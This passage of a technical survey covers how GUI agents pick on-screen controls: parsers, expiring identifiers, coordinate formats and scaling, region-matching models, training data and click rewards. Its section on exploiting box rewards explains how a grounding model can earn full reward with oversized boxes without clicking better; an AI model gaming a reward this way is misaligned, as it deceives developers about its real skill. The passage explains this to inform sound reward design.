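These figures measure only $p$, because every target had a box. A parser also has an $r$, the share of targets that it detects, and an agent can't select an icon without a box. Accuracy on ScreenSpot, the test introduced with SeeClick, reflects both. OmniParser raised GPT-4V's accuracy on this test from 16.2% to 73.0%. With a general-purpose detector and no descriptions, accuracy was 58.4%. Adding descriptions raised it by about 10 points, and switching to Lu and colleagues' own detector raised it by another 4.3.

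A list of controls from a screen parser can be as useful as one from the page's code. On the three Mind2Web test sets, GPT-4V with OmniParser completed 39.4%, 36.5% and 42.0% of steps, compared with 40.2%, 32.4% and 36.8% for SeeAct, which chose from a text list. But a parser supplies only boxes and descriptions, so the agent has to use synthetic clicks.

The second version has a larger training set and detects small elements better. Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues report in *OmniParser V2* that it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 0.8% to 39.6%. That was the best result at the time, though small models that return coordinates directly have since passed 60% on the same test. Microsoft says OmniParser V2 takes an average of 0.6 seconds to process a screenshot on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. An agent has to repeat this processing whenever the screen changes.

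### Where selection goes wrong

Two elements often have the same name. The editor's list contains `button "Save"` twice, as e5 in the toolbar and e15 in the dialog, and only the indentation shows which button belongs where. A program that flattens the tree into a plain list loses this information. News sites repeat names even more, because the same section title may appear in the top bar, at the side and in the footer. Khan and Khan's ranker failed on 81 of the 304 instructions, and in 30 of these it picked another element with exactly the target's text. Adding each element's position to its entry raised accuracy on instructions that quoted the target's text from 80.6% to 86.5%. Adding the heading of the surrounding section made no measurable difference.

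The other 51 failures were on instructions such as "click the fourth link". The ranker scored each element separately, so it had no direct way to count. It got about half of these instructions right, and including positions didn't help. A language model that is given the whole list at least has the information it needs to count.

**Expired identifiers.** An identifier applies to only one reading of the page. In Playwright, references are valid only until the page changes, and using one that no longer exists returns an error. A reused number is more dangerous. Vardanyan describes an update that replaces a "Cancel" button with a "Delete" button and gives it the same reference, 10. An agent working from the old list would then delete something instead of cancelling. To prevent this, Vardanyan's program puts a version number before each reference, such as 1:10, and rejects any action with an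 outdated version. Identifiers that are never reused would also solve the problem, but they have to be longer and use more tokens. In either case the agent needs a new list after each change, which is why the working cycle in Playwright's *Getting Started* ends with a new snapshot after every action.

A visible control may be missing from the agent's list. Playwright's *Vision Mode* gives the example of a gear icon without an accessible name. The agent doesn't find the icon in the list, so it takes a screenshot and clicks at the icon's approximate position. The controls in the settings panel that opens have proper names, so the agent goes back to using references. The floppy-disk icon in the editor could cause the same problem if its developer never named it. Vardanyan found unnamed buttons even in well-known form builders, often on date pickers and dropdowns. Applications such as Google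 Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their content on a canvas, an area of pixels whose contents have no entries in the DOM. For these cases, Vardanyan's agent sends a screenshot to a separate vision model, which returns a list such as `ref=5 "14 November"` so that the main model can keep using references.

**Crowded marks.** Numbers and boxes can hide the text and icons that the model needs to see. Vardanyan found that marks work well with a handful of controls but become unreadable on a calendar whose days are each 24 pixels wide, because the labels overlap. A text list avoids this problem. A program could also mark only the most likely candidates, but then the model can't select the correct control if the filter has left it out.

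A complete list of the controls on a screen takes more computation to process than a shorter list and includes more irrelevant controls. If each list takes 10,000 tokens and the program keeps them all, 20 actions add up to 200,000 tokens. Vardanyan's program keeps only the latest list, which also prevents the model from choosing an expired identifier from an earlier one.

Shorter lists don't always lead to better choices, however. Takeshita and colleagues tested several versions of the accessibility list on 358 OSWorld tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model. With the full list, the model completed 15.6% of tasks. An existing method that keeps only the lines relevant to the task reached 15.1%, and removing duplicates, irrelevant elements and long passages of text left the rate at 15.6%. When they combined these removals with separating open dialogs from the background and grouping elements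 by region, such as the taskbar or the main content, the rate rose to 20.7%. This version used only 22% of the original tokens. Separating dialogs or grouping elements without the other changes lowered the rate to 13.4%, so the improvement came from the combination.

In one example, a privacy notice covered a flight-booking page. The ordinary list did not separate the notice from the page behind it, and the agent kept trying to use the booking form and failed. With the dialog step, which listed the notice separately, the agent set the necessary switches, confirmed the notice and continued with the booking.

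## Pointing with screen coordinates

An agent can also select a control by pointing: the model receives a screenshot and returns coordinates, and the program clicks there. This works for anything visible, including the unnamed icons and canvas drawings that a list of elements leaves out. But the model has to find the exact spot itself, and the program has to convert the model's coordinates into the units the mouse uses. A mistake in either step puts the click in the wrong place.

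### From a screenshot to two numbers

Agents use vision-language models for this, which take images and text as input and write text. A click takes six steps:

1. The program captures the screen and, if necessary, shrinks the picture to a size that the model accepts.
2. The model's vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns them into visual tokens, lists of numbers that represent what each patch shows. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, one token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1280 × 720 picture becomes a grid of about 46 × 26 tokens.
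3. The model adds a code for the row and column of each token.
4. It processes the visual tokens together with the instruction.
5. It writes the answer one text token at a time, for example "x=523, y=217".
6. The program extracts the two numbers, converts them and clicks.

*Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model gets information about position only from the codes from step 3. The model has to learn from examples which digits correspond to each code, and what it learns on small screens may not work on larger ones.

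A larger screenshot shows more detail but uses more tokens. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that screenshots below 960 × 540 pixels lose too much detail for small controls, and gives a limit of 3.75 million pixels for Claude Opus 4.7. A 2560 × 1440 screen fits within that limit, but a 3840 × 2160 ("4K") screen, with 8.3 million pixels, does not. OpenAI recommends sending screenshots at their original resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this makes clicks more accurate.

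### What the numbers refer to

Suppose the Save icon fills 24 × 24 pixels on a 4K screen and is centred at (3000, 120). The program shrinks the screenshot to 1280 × 720, a third of the size in each direction. In the model's picture, the icon is only 8 × 8 pixels and its centre is at (1000, 40). Models can give this location in several formats:

| Format | Answer for the Save icon | How the program finds the point on the screen |
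|---|---|---|
| Absolute pixels | (1000, 40) | Multiply by 3, the ratio of screen size to picture size |
| Fractions of the picture | (0.781, 0.056) | Multiply by the screen's width and height |
| Grid from 0 to 1000 | (781, 56) | Divide by 1000, then multiply by width and height |
| Box on the same grid | [778, 50, 784, 61] | Take the centre, (781, 55.5), and convert it like a grid point |

Absolute pixels are precise, but the program needs the exact size of the picture that the model received. Grid positions don't depend on that size, but on this screen one grid step is 3.84 pixels horizontally and 2.16 vertically, so the icon is only about six steps wide. The unequal steps are one reason Wang and colleagues trained their models on raw pixel values.

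The formats look alike, so a program can easily confuse them. If it treated the grid answer (781, 56) as pixels in the picture, it would click at (2343, 168) on the screen, 657 pixels to the left of the icon's centre.

A box shows how far the control extends, but the model has to write four numbers instead of two. Kumbhar, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards GUI Agents*, use boxes on the 0 to 1000 grid and count an answer as correct if the centre of the predicted box lies inside the true one. The predicted edges can therefore be inaccurate without causing a wrong click.

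The answer can also contain more than a location. A prompt in the *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes how to make training data from video tutorials, asks for the target's centre in absolute pixels, a confidence value, and whether the target is on the screen. If it isn't, the model should return [0, 0], so a program that reads only the point would click in the top-left corner.

### One click converted in full

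Many high-resolution screens use display scaling, which makes text and controls large enough to read. At 200% scaling, the operating system draws everything at twice the size and treats a 3840 × 2160 screen as 1920 × 1080 logical units. Some mouse functions take coordinates in physical pixels, and others take them in logical units.

Suppose the model returns (1001, 41), one pixel to the right of the Save icon's centre and one below it. The program first converts from the picture to the physical screen:

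$$\left(1001 \times \tfrac{3840}{1280},\; 41 \times \tfrac{2160}{720}\right) = (3003, 123).$$

The icon extends from 2988 to 3012 horizontally and from 108 to 132 vertically, so this point is inside it. The model's error of one pixel has become three. If the mouse function expects logical units, the program also divides by the display scaling:

$$\left(\tfrac{3003}{2},\; \tfrac{123}{2}\right) = (1501.5, 61.5).$$

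Rounding to whole units does no harm here, because the icon is 12 units wide. With the same mouse function, leaving out a conversion has these results:

| Conversions | Position sent to the mouse | Where the click lands, in physical pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1501.5, 61.5) | (3003, 123), on the icon |
| Only from picture to screen | (3003, 123) | Nowhere valid, because the screen is only 1,920 units wide |
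| Only from physical to logical | (500.5, 20.5) | (1001, 41), about 2,000 pixels too far left |
| Neither | (1001, 41) | (2002, 82), about 1,000 pixels too far left |

Dividing by 2 is also a mistake when the mouse function expects physical pixels. The click would land at about (1502, 62), half as far from the left edge as the icon.

Anthropic says the scaling problem is common on macOS, where screenshots often have twice the resolution of the screen coordinates. It also warns that its 4.6 family of models silently shrinks images of 1920 × 1080 and above. Without the new size, a program may use the wrong scaling ratio, so it is safer for the program to resize screenshots itself and record both sizes.

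Unlike a model's mistakes, conversion errors grow in proportion to the distance from the top-left corner of the screen, where both coordinates are zero. A developer can detect them without running the model by clicking a few known points across the screen.

### The case against coordinates as text

In *GUI-Actor* (2025), researchers from Microsoft and two universities argue that writing coordinates as text is a poor way to point, for three reasons.

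Coordinates written as text only weakly connect what the model sees with its location on the screen. The model turns visual information into digits with the same mechanism it uses to write words, and nothing in its design ties those digits to a place in the picture. *One Forward Beats Two* (2026) reports supporting evidence from another model, whose intermediate layers can highlight the right region even when the coordinates it finally writes are wrong.

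Training also treats only one point as correct, even when many would work. The Save icon covers 64 pixels in the model's picture, and a click on any of them opens the same dialog. If the target in the training example is (1000, 40), an answer of (998, 40) counts as an error, although it would hit the icon.

The model receives the screenshot as patches but has to output pixel coordinates. The Save icon takes up 64 of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 patch, or about 8%. In this example, the whole icon is in the patch that runs from 980 to 1008 horizontally and from 28 to 56 vertically. Another 8-pixel icon four pixels to its left would be in the same patch. One visual token would then have to represent both icons and the background, and the model would have to work out from that token which side to click.

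### Matching regions instead of writing numbers

GUI-Actor, the model presented in the paper, compares the instruction directly with regions of the picture. It is a vision-language model with an added component, the action head, and it works as follows:

1. The model writes a click command as usual, but puts a special placeholder where the coordinates would be. Its internal representation of the placeholder combines information from the screenshot and the instruction.
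2. The action head lets the visual tokens exchange information, so that tokens belonging to the same control become more alike.
3. Two small networks convert the placeholder and each visual token into vectors of the same kind, $z$ for the placeholder and $z_i$ for token $i$.
4. The action head scores how well each token matches the placeholder and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(z^\top z_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(z^\top z_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

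where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $M$ the number of visual tokens. The regions with the highest shares are the candidates for the click.

During training, every patch that overlaps the target's bounding box counts as correct. If a button overlaps eight patches, the model learns to give each a share of one eighth, rather than treating one point inside the button as the only right answer.

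Developers can view the scores as a map of the screen to see which regions the model rated highly. The scores also provide several candidate locations at once. By contrast, when the researchers sampled repeated answers from models that write coordinates, most were nearly identical, such as (0.898, 0.667) and (0.899, 0.666).

A second small model, the verifier, then chooses among up to 20 candidates. The program draws a hollow red circle at the best-scoring candidate and gives the verifier the marked screenshot and the instruction. The verifier assigns probabilities to "True" and "False", and the program calculates

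$$s = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

If $s$ is above a threshold, the program accepts the candidate; otherwise it moves the circle to the next one. The threshold was 0.95 on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test with high-resolution professional software, and 0.8 on ScreenSpot. The researchers trained the verifier on screenshots with the circle on the correct control, on another control, or at a random point outside the target.

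The table shows how often each model hit the target. All of them build on Qwen2-VL-7B, and UGround and UI-TARS write coordinates as text:

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B without further training | 1.6% | 55.3% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 31.1% | 86.3% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 35.7% | 89.5% |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 40.7% | 88.3% |
| GUI-Actor-7B with verifier | 44.2% | 89.7% |
| GUI-Actor-7B, only the added parts trained | 22.9% | 73.5% |
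| The same with verifier | 35.8% | 81.3% |

GUI-Actor had a clear advantage on the high-resolution test. On ordinary screens, GUI-Actor scored slightly below UI-TARS when it ran without the verifier and about the same when it ran with it. The verifier adds time because each candidate it checks requires another run of a model.

The last two rows of the table support the first criticism. The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained only 103 million new parameters, yet accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 1.6% to 22.9%. The original model must already have recognised many of the controls but been unable to give their locations.

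The researchers trained another model, Aguvis-7B, on the same data to write coordinates. It scored 15.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it wrote points and 13.8% when it wrote boxes, so describing the target's extent in text didn't help. The advantage of region matching is probably smaller than these scores suggest, because the published version of Aguvis-7B scored 22.9%.

In a test on 49 Windows tasks with GPT-4o as the planner, GUI-Actor completed six (12.2%) and Aguvis completed two (4.0%). With so few completed tasks, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

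Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *V2P*, argue that models of this kind do too little to account for the background. Their model learns to suppress background regions and concentrate its scores at the centre of the target.

### Position markers

Wang and colleagues kept coordinates as text but made them easier for the model to work out. Their method, RULER, inserts extra tokens before the picture. Each token contains a pixel value as text and has the same position code as the patches that begin at that value. The model can find the token whose position is closest to the target, copy its value and add the remaining distance, as a person would with gridlines on a map.

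With 28-pixel patches and a marker at every eighth patch, the markers for the 1280 × 720 picture are 0, 224, 448, 672, 896 and 1120. To give the Save icon's horizontal position, the model copies 896 and adds 104 to get 1000. It uses the same markers for the vertical position, copying 0 and adding 40. The amount it adds is always less than 224, even on a much larger screen.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on screenshots of websites with and without the markers. With the markers, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 37.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 86.8% to 87.7% on ScreenSpot. The paper's introduction gives a larger improvement, from 31.1% to 37.2%, but 31.1% is the score it lists for UGround, a different model.

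The markers make up less than 1% of the tokens for large screens and at most 2.8% for small phone screens, but developers have to train the model to use them. Wider spacing can also cause problems on phones, where a marker at every sixteenth patch may leave only one on the screen.

Wang and colleagues also changed the position codes. In Qwen2.5-VL, the parts of the code that change quickly from one patch to the next help to separate neighbouring patches, while the parts that change slowly help with long distances. The model uses the faster parts for height and the slower ones for width. Wang and colleagues split both kinds evenly between height and width. In a model trained from scratch, this raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro only from 29.2% to 29.4%, and adding markers raised it to 32.1%. The developers of Qwen3-VL independently adopted a nearly identical code.

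*GUI-Lens* (2026) also gives the model reference points, in this case the approximate positions of text and icons on the screen. As with OmniParser, separate programs first have to find these items on each new screen, but the model receives their positions instead of numbered boxes. It can click anywhere, so it can still click the right place if the programs miss an icon or locate one imprecisely.

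### Choosing a pixel within a patch

Matching regions avoids translating a location into digits, but one score per patch can't distinguish two icons in the same patch. The patch with the Save icon has its centre at (994, 42), while the icon's left edge is at x = 996. A system that chose the right patch and clicked its centre would miss the icon by two pixels.

*Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses a model that predicts a separate value for every pixel in each visual token's patch. Together, these values form a mask of the places where a click would work. The program keeps the pixels with a value above 0.5, finds the largest connected area and clicks its centre. The model learns the mask from ordinary bounding boxes.

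Wang and Huang compared three ways of pointing on the same small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B:

| Output | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as text | 86.48% | 88.92% | 42.76% |
| One score per patch (GUI-Actor) | 87.26% | 89.47% | 39.41% |
| One score per pixel (Seg2Click) | 87.42% | 89.94% | 44.28% |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the model that wrote coordinates as text beat a reproduction of GUI-Actor, the reverse of the result on Qwen2-VL. The model that used a mask scored highest on all three tests, but on ScreenSpot-Pro it got only 24 more of the 1,581 targets right than the model that wrote coordinates.

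The newer base model probably explains much of this reversal. Qwen2-VL-7B hit almost no targets on ScreenSpot-Pro without further training, while the smaller Qwen3.5-4B hits 55.0% of them. The link between position and digits was weak in the older model, and its successors evidently learned it much better, but small controls that share a patch are still a problem.

*PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses where to click in two steps. It first scores each visual token against the instruction and chooses one, then scores the 1,024 pixels in that token's 32 × 32 patch and clicks the highest-scoring pixel. The model does both steps in a single run, without generating text.

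An early version chose a patch containing at least part of the target for 1,070 of the 1,581 targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, but in 251 of these cases it then clicked a part of the patch outside the target. Training it with scores from a slower model that searches the screen step by step reduced these errors to 185.

A model can give the target's pixels a high total probability and still miss, because the program clicks only the single most probable pixel. In an example from Tian and colleagues, ten target pixels have a probability of 0.09 each and one pixel outside the target has 0.10, so the click misses even though the target has 90% of the probability. Instead of training for total probability, they trained the model to rank target pixels above all others in the patch, which raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 4.1 points.

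### Boxes by diffusion

Diffusion models start with a row of blanks and write all parts of an answer in parallel. At each step, the model fills in every blank, keeps the values it gives high probability and blanks out the rest to try again. This could in principle be faster than writing one token at a time, and each coordinate can influence all the others.

Kumbhar and colleagues adapted LLaDA-V, an existing diffusion model, to produce an action and a box. A second phase predicts the bottom-right corner once the top-left corner is known. This raised accuracy by 1.3 to 6.1 points on four test sets, but made the model slower.

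They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes one token at a time, on the same 120,000 examples:

| Test set | Diffusion model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 83.9%, 5.4 s | 81.9%, 1.1 s |
| ScreenSpot, web text | 74.8%, 4.2 s | 83.0%, 1.1 s |
| ScreenSpot, web icons | 63.1%, 6.5 s | 85.4%, 1.1 s |
| VisualWebArena | 67.5%, 5.5 s | 87.2%, 1.1 s |

The diffusion model, LLaDA-V, was slightly better than Qwen2.5-VL on Mind2Web and clearly worse elsewhere, and it took four to six times as long. It needed 23 steps per answer, about as many as Qwen2.5-VL needed to write its answer token by token, so generating tokens in parallel saved no steps. The accuracy figures don't show whether diffusion itself is worse, because Qwen2.5-VL had already learned to locate objects in pictures before this training and LLaDA-V had not.

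### Coordinate text in current models

Models that write coordinates as text are still among the most accurate. Tian and colleagues ran a range of models themselves on ScreenSpot, ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro and the feasible items of OSWorld-G. The table gives the average accuracy and time per target over the four tests, with ScreenSpot-Pro shown separately:

| Model | How it gives the position | Average | ScreenSpot-Pro | Time |
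|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Text | 84.96% | 72.04% | 0.58 s |
| PixelOne-Pro-35B-A3B | Patch, then pixel | 83.77% | 72.04% | 0.43 s |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Text | 81.33% | 69.64% | 1.09 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Text | 80.41% | 59.96% | 2.32 s |
| Seg2Click-9B | Mask | 75.43% | 55.34% | 0.35 s |
| V2P-7B | Patch scores | 73.36% | 52.31% | 2.49 s |
| GUI-Swift-4B | Fixed coordinate intervals | 62.59% | 29.22% | 0.12 s |

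These models differ in size and training as well as output format, so the table can't show which format is best. But models that write coordinates as numbers can be highly accurate. Qwen3.6, a general model without special training for interfaces, has a higher average than the mask and patch-score models.

A model that answers in text takes longer when its answer is longer. UI-Venus-2 runs its language model an average of 10.7 times per target and GUI-Owl 34.7 times, while PixelOne runs its model once. GUI-Swift is faster still. It divides the width and height of the screen into fixed intervals and picks the most likely ones in a single run. But it shrinks large screenshots, and each interval covers more pixels on a larger screen. Both limitations are consistent with its low score on ScreenSpot-Pro.

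Commercial agents also use coordinates. In Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 requests a click at [512, 742]. In sample code from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra writes short Python programs that control the mouse using screenshot coordinates. A model needs no extra parts to write positions as text, so one model can plan, type and click. A separate grounder such as PixelOne would save about 0.15 seconds per click compared with UI-Venus-2, or 1.5 seconds over a ten-click task.

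## Training models to point

A model learns to point from examples that combine a screenshot, an instruction and the location of the right control. Training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the recorded location. In reinforcement learning, it tries several answers, and a program scores each one against the control's bounding box. Both stages depend on the examples, so the model will probably do badly on kinds of controls that rarely appear in them.

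### Where the examples come from

Training examples are easiest to collect from software that already describes its own controls. A program loads a web page, reads each element's text and position from the browser, and uses the text as the instruction. The first large collections, from 2024, relied mostly on this method. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports 3 million elements in the data for SeeClick, 9 million for UGround and 14.5 million for OS-Atlas. The OS-Atlas data includes 1.2 million desktop elements, which a program found by going through accessibility trees.

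Harvested examples have the same gaps as their sources. Feizi and colleagues expect web data to contain too many controls with text and too few small icons, and note that accessibility trees often have missing or imprecise labels. Xie and colleagues found misaligned boxes in the SeeClick and OS-Atlas data, so they kept only the examples where the prediction of an existing model, UI-TARS-72B, roughly matched the label. This filter removes wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labeled examples that UI-TARS-72B gets wrong, from which a new model could learn a lot.

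A second approach is to build the screens. For JEDI, a collection of 4 million examples, Xie and colleagues worked at three levels:

- **Icons:** They gathered icons from code repositories and websites, and extracted others from the program files of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu software.
- **Components:** They took sample code for sliders, tables and similar parts from libraries that web developers use. A language model adapted the code to a purpose, such as a slider for an air conditioner, and a browser framework rendered it. The exact position of every part is then known.
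- **Layouts:** They exported whole screens from design templates, which include the designers' own boxes. They also took screenshots of real applications and had OmniParser's detector draw the boxes.

GPT-4o and Claude then described how the elements look and what they do. In some examples, the model has to find an element, and in others it is given a box and has to describe what is inside.

The total of 4 million examples overstates the variety. According to the paper's statistics, about 2.3 million of them come from only 8,000 or so layout screens, each used hundreds of times. Feizi and colleagues point out that synthetic screens also tend to be simpler than real desktop software. Accuracy still rose with more data when Xie and colleagues trained a small model on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the collection for the same number of steps. Mixing the three levels gave steadier gains than adding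 more data from one level.

Even after training on JEDI's examples of infeasible instructions, the model rarely declined such instructions. This may be partly because Xie and colleagues used only a random 5% of the 2.6 million examples, or about 133,000.

The third and most expensive approach is to have people label the screens. For GroundCUA, Feizi and colleagues had annotators carry out more than 10,000 everyday tasks in 87 open-source desktop applications. The researchers took the frame just before each action from the recordings, and the annotators drew a box around every visible element and named it. The dataset has 3.56 million elements on about 56,000 screenshots, or 64 per screenshot, compared with 7 to 14 in most earlier collections. The average box covers 0.13% of the screenshot. A language model wrote the instructions from these labels. GroundCUA has since become part of a larger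 collection of recorded demonstrations, *CUA-Suite* (2026).

| Source of examples | What supplies the box | Likely weakness of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The browser's layout | Small icons without text |
| Accessibility trees | The application's developers | Unnamed controls, and clicks slightly off target |
| Synthesis (JEDI) | Rendering code, design files or a detector | Crowded, irregular real screens |
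| Annotation (GroundCUA) | People | Web pages and phones, which it doesn't cover |

To compare sources of training data, Feizi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 100,000 examples from each of five collections. GroundCUA gave the highest average accuracy across four tests, ahead of JEDI, UGround, Aguvis and the desktop part of OS-Atlas. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 700,000 GroundCUA examples, averaged 69.2% on five tests, 13.1 points more than JEDI-7B, which was trained on about 9 million. The lead falls to 7.9 points without UI-Vision, a test that covers mostly the same applications as GroundCUA. On ScreenSpot-v2, which includes phones and web pages, JEDI-7B scored higher, at 91.7% to 89.3%.

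### Learning the recorded answer

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives the screenshot $I$ and the instruction $x$, and training raises the probability of the recorded answer $y$, such as "(1000, 40)". The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it.

This loss depends on the probability of the recorded digits, not on distance on the screen. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and the recorded horizontal position is 1000. An answer of 999 is one pixel away but shares no digits with it, while 1100 is 100 pixels away and differs in only one digit. During training, the model also predicts each digit from the correct preceding digits, but in use it has to rely on the digits it has already written, which may be wrong.

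Despite these limits, supervised training works well with good examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 29.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro before training on GroundCUA and 50.2% after it.

### Learning from a checkable reward

In reinforcement learning, a program checks whether the model's click would work, so training doesn't need one exact answer. The usual reward, called the hit reward, is 1 if the click lands inside the control's bounding box and 0 otherwise. Many systems add a small reward or penalty for the format of the model's output, so that the program can always extract the coordinates.

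The most common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model samples several answers to the same instruction, and the program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the others in the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon},$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

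Take the Save icon in the 1280 × 720 picture, which fills the box from (996, 36) to (1004, 44). The model samples four clicks:

| Click | Where it lands | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1001, 41) | On the icon | 1 | +1.73 |
| (1006, 40) | 2 pixels to the right of it | 0 | −0.58 |
| (1020, 40) | 16 pixels to the right of it | 0 | −0.58 |
| (640, 360) | In the middle of the screen | 0 | −0.58 |

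The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the hit gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73$ and each miss gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. If two of the four clicks had hit, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a hit gets a larger advantage when hits are rarer.

If all the clicks hit or all miss, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. Developers therefore select examples of medium difficulty. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026), a study of what a reward should count as correct, leaves out examples that the untrained model hits in all eight samples. Shi and colleagues keep only those that their model hits one to three times out of four.

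GRPO also limits how much the model can change. It caps the effect of each update and can penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one from before this stage. Some developers drop the penalty. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping it when training agents on whole tasks, because several actions may be right at a step while the recording contains only one. The program then scores good alternatives as failures, and the penalty limits how far those wrong scores can move the model.

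Reinforcement learning adds less when supervised training has already gone well. It raised the average score of Feizi and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model from 66.4% to 68.4%, and that of their 7-billion-parameter model from 69.2% to 70.5%. Models first trained on other datasets gained more, but the reinforcement learning examples came from GroundCUA, so those models were also seeing better data for the first time. Reinforcement learning alone can also do worse than supervised training. In *GuirlVG* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL scored 72.6% on ScreenSpot without further training, 79.2% after 500 steps of standard reinforcement learning, and 82.6% after 500 steps of supervised training.

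### Hits, distances and Gaussians

The hit reward gives a click two pixels outside the target the same score as a click far from it. Several groups have tried rewards that give partial credit for near misses.

Feizi and colleagues use a distance reward with six steps, from −1 to 1. The reward rises towards the centre inside the box and falls with distance outside it, relative to the largest distance possible on that screen.

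Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, use a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve of the normal distribution, because people's clicks also cluster around the centre of a control. For a click at $(x, y)$ and a control centred at $(c_x, c_y)$, the reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-c_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y-c_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are half the control's width and height. The reward therefore falls off quickly around a small icon and slowly around a large button. For the Save icon, both are 4 pixels, and the four clicks earn:

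| Click | Hit | Stepped distance | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1001, 41) | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| (1006, 40) | 0 | −0.1 | 0.32 |
| (1020, 40) | 0 | −0.1 | 0.000004 |
| (640, 360) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The stepped reward gives −0.1 to any miss within about 120 pixels, so it distinguishes rough guesses from wild ones but can't train the model to be precise at the edge of an icon. The Gaussian reward does favor precision there. Its value is tiny at a distance of 20 pixels, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the other three clicks all earned zero, the click at (1020, 40) would have an advantage of about +1.1, even with an $\varepsilon$ of one millionth. The Gaussian reward is therefore useful when every click misses and the hit reward provides no training signal. The drawback is that the model gets credit for a near miss even if it clicked the Print icon.

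Tang and colleagues' model predicts a box and clicks its centre, so they add a second Gaussian reward for how closely the box matches the target's size and position. On ScreenSpot-v2, the model reached 93.3% accuracy with Gaussian rewards and 87.4% with the hit reward. Accuracy was 88.4% when the Gaussian applied only inside the box, and 87.8% when it had the same width for all controls.

However, the paper also lists 88.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they started from. Training with the hit reward apparently made it slightly worse, so this was a weak baseline, and other comparisons find much smaller differences:

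- Shi and colleagues tested three rewards on Qwen3-VL-4B. The average over five tests was 69.6% with a distance reward, 70.5% with the hit reward and 70.8% with a Gaussian.
- The *MAI-UI Technical Report* says that graded rewards performed about as well as the hit reward, so its developers kept the simpler one.
- *Right Click, Wrong Box* compared the hit reward with one that also credits clicks outside the box if they have the same effect. Over three repeated runs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the choice of reward made no stable difference.

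The last result suggests that scoring errors mostly average out when a model learns single clicks. According to the paper, the richer reward had almost no room to improve results in its test, so such a reward could still help elsewhere.

A reward can cover confidence as well as location. In *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model gives a confidence value with each proposed click and gets a higher reward when that value matches the click's quality. A program could check before clicking when the value is low.

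### How a model can exploit a box reward

Some models return a box, and the program clicks its centre. Developers can then reward the model for how much its box overlaps the true one. They usually measure this with intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

Both the hit reward and IoU allow reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. The hit reward depends only on the box's centre, so the box can be any size. For example, a box from (900, 0) to (1100, 80) is centred on the Save icon and earns the full hit reward, although it is 250 times as large as the icon.

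IoU penalises that box heavily, but it can favour oversized boxes in another way. Suppose the model isn't sure exactly where the icon is:

| Predicted box | IoU | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Right size, 6 pixels too far right | 0.14 | 2 pixels from the icon |
| 20 × 20 pixels, with the icon in its top-left corner | 0.16 | Nearly 3 pixels from the icon |

The large box gets a slightly higher reward, although a click on its centre would land further from the target. A model can therefore increase its reward by drawing large boxes that are sure to contain the target, without getting better at clicking.

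GUI-G1, a 2025 model, addresses this by controlling the size of the box. According to Shi and colleagues, its reward combines hits, overlap and the size of the element, so neither trick earns the full reward. Pei and colleagues use a weighted sum of the hit reward and IoU, and *GUI-C²* (2026) also combines the two. *GUI-C²* uses the box to decide whether to look at the target more closely. An agent that only needs a place to click can avoid the problem by asking for a point instead of a box.

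### Training in both directions

Most datasets have only a few instructions for each control, while users can ask for it in many ways. BiGrounder, the model by Shi and colleagues, learns to write more instructions for a known control and then has to find the control from those instructions.

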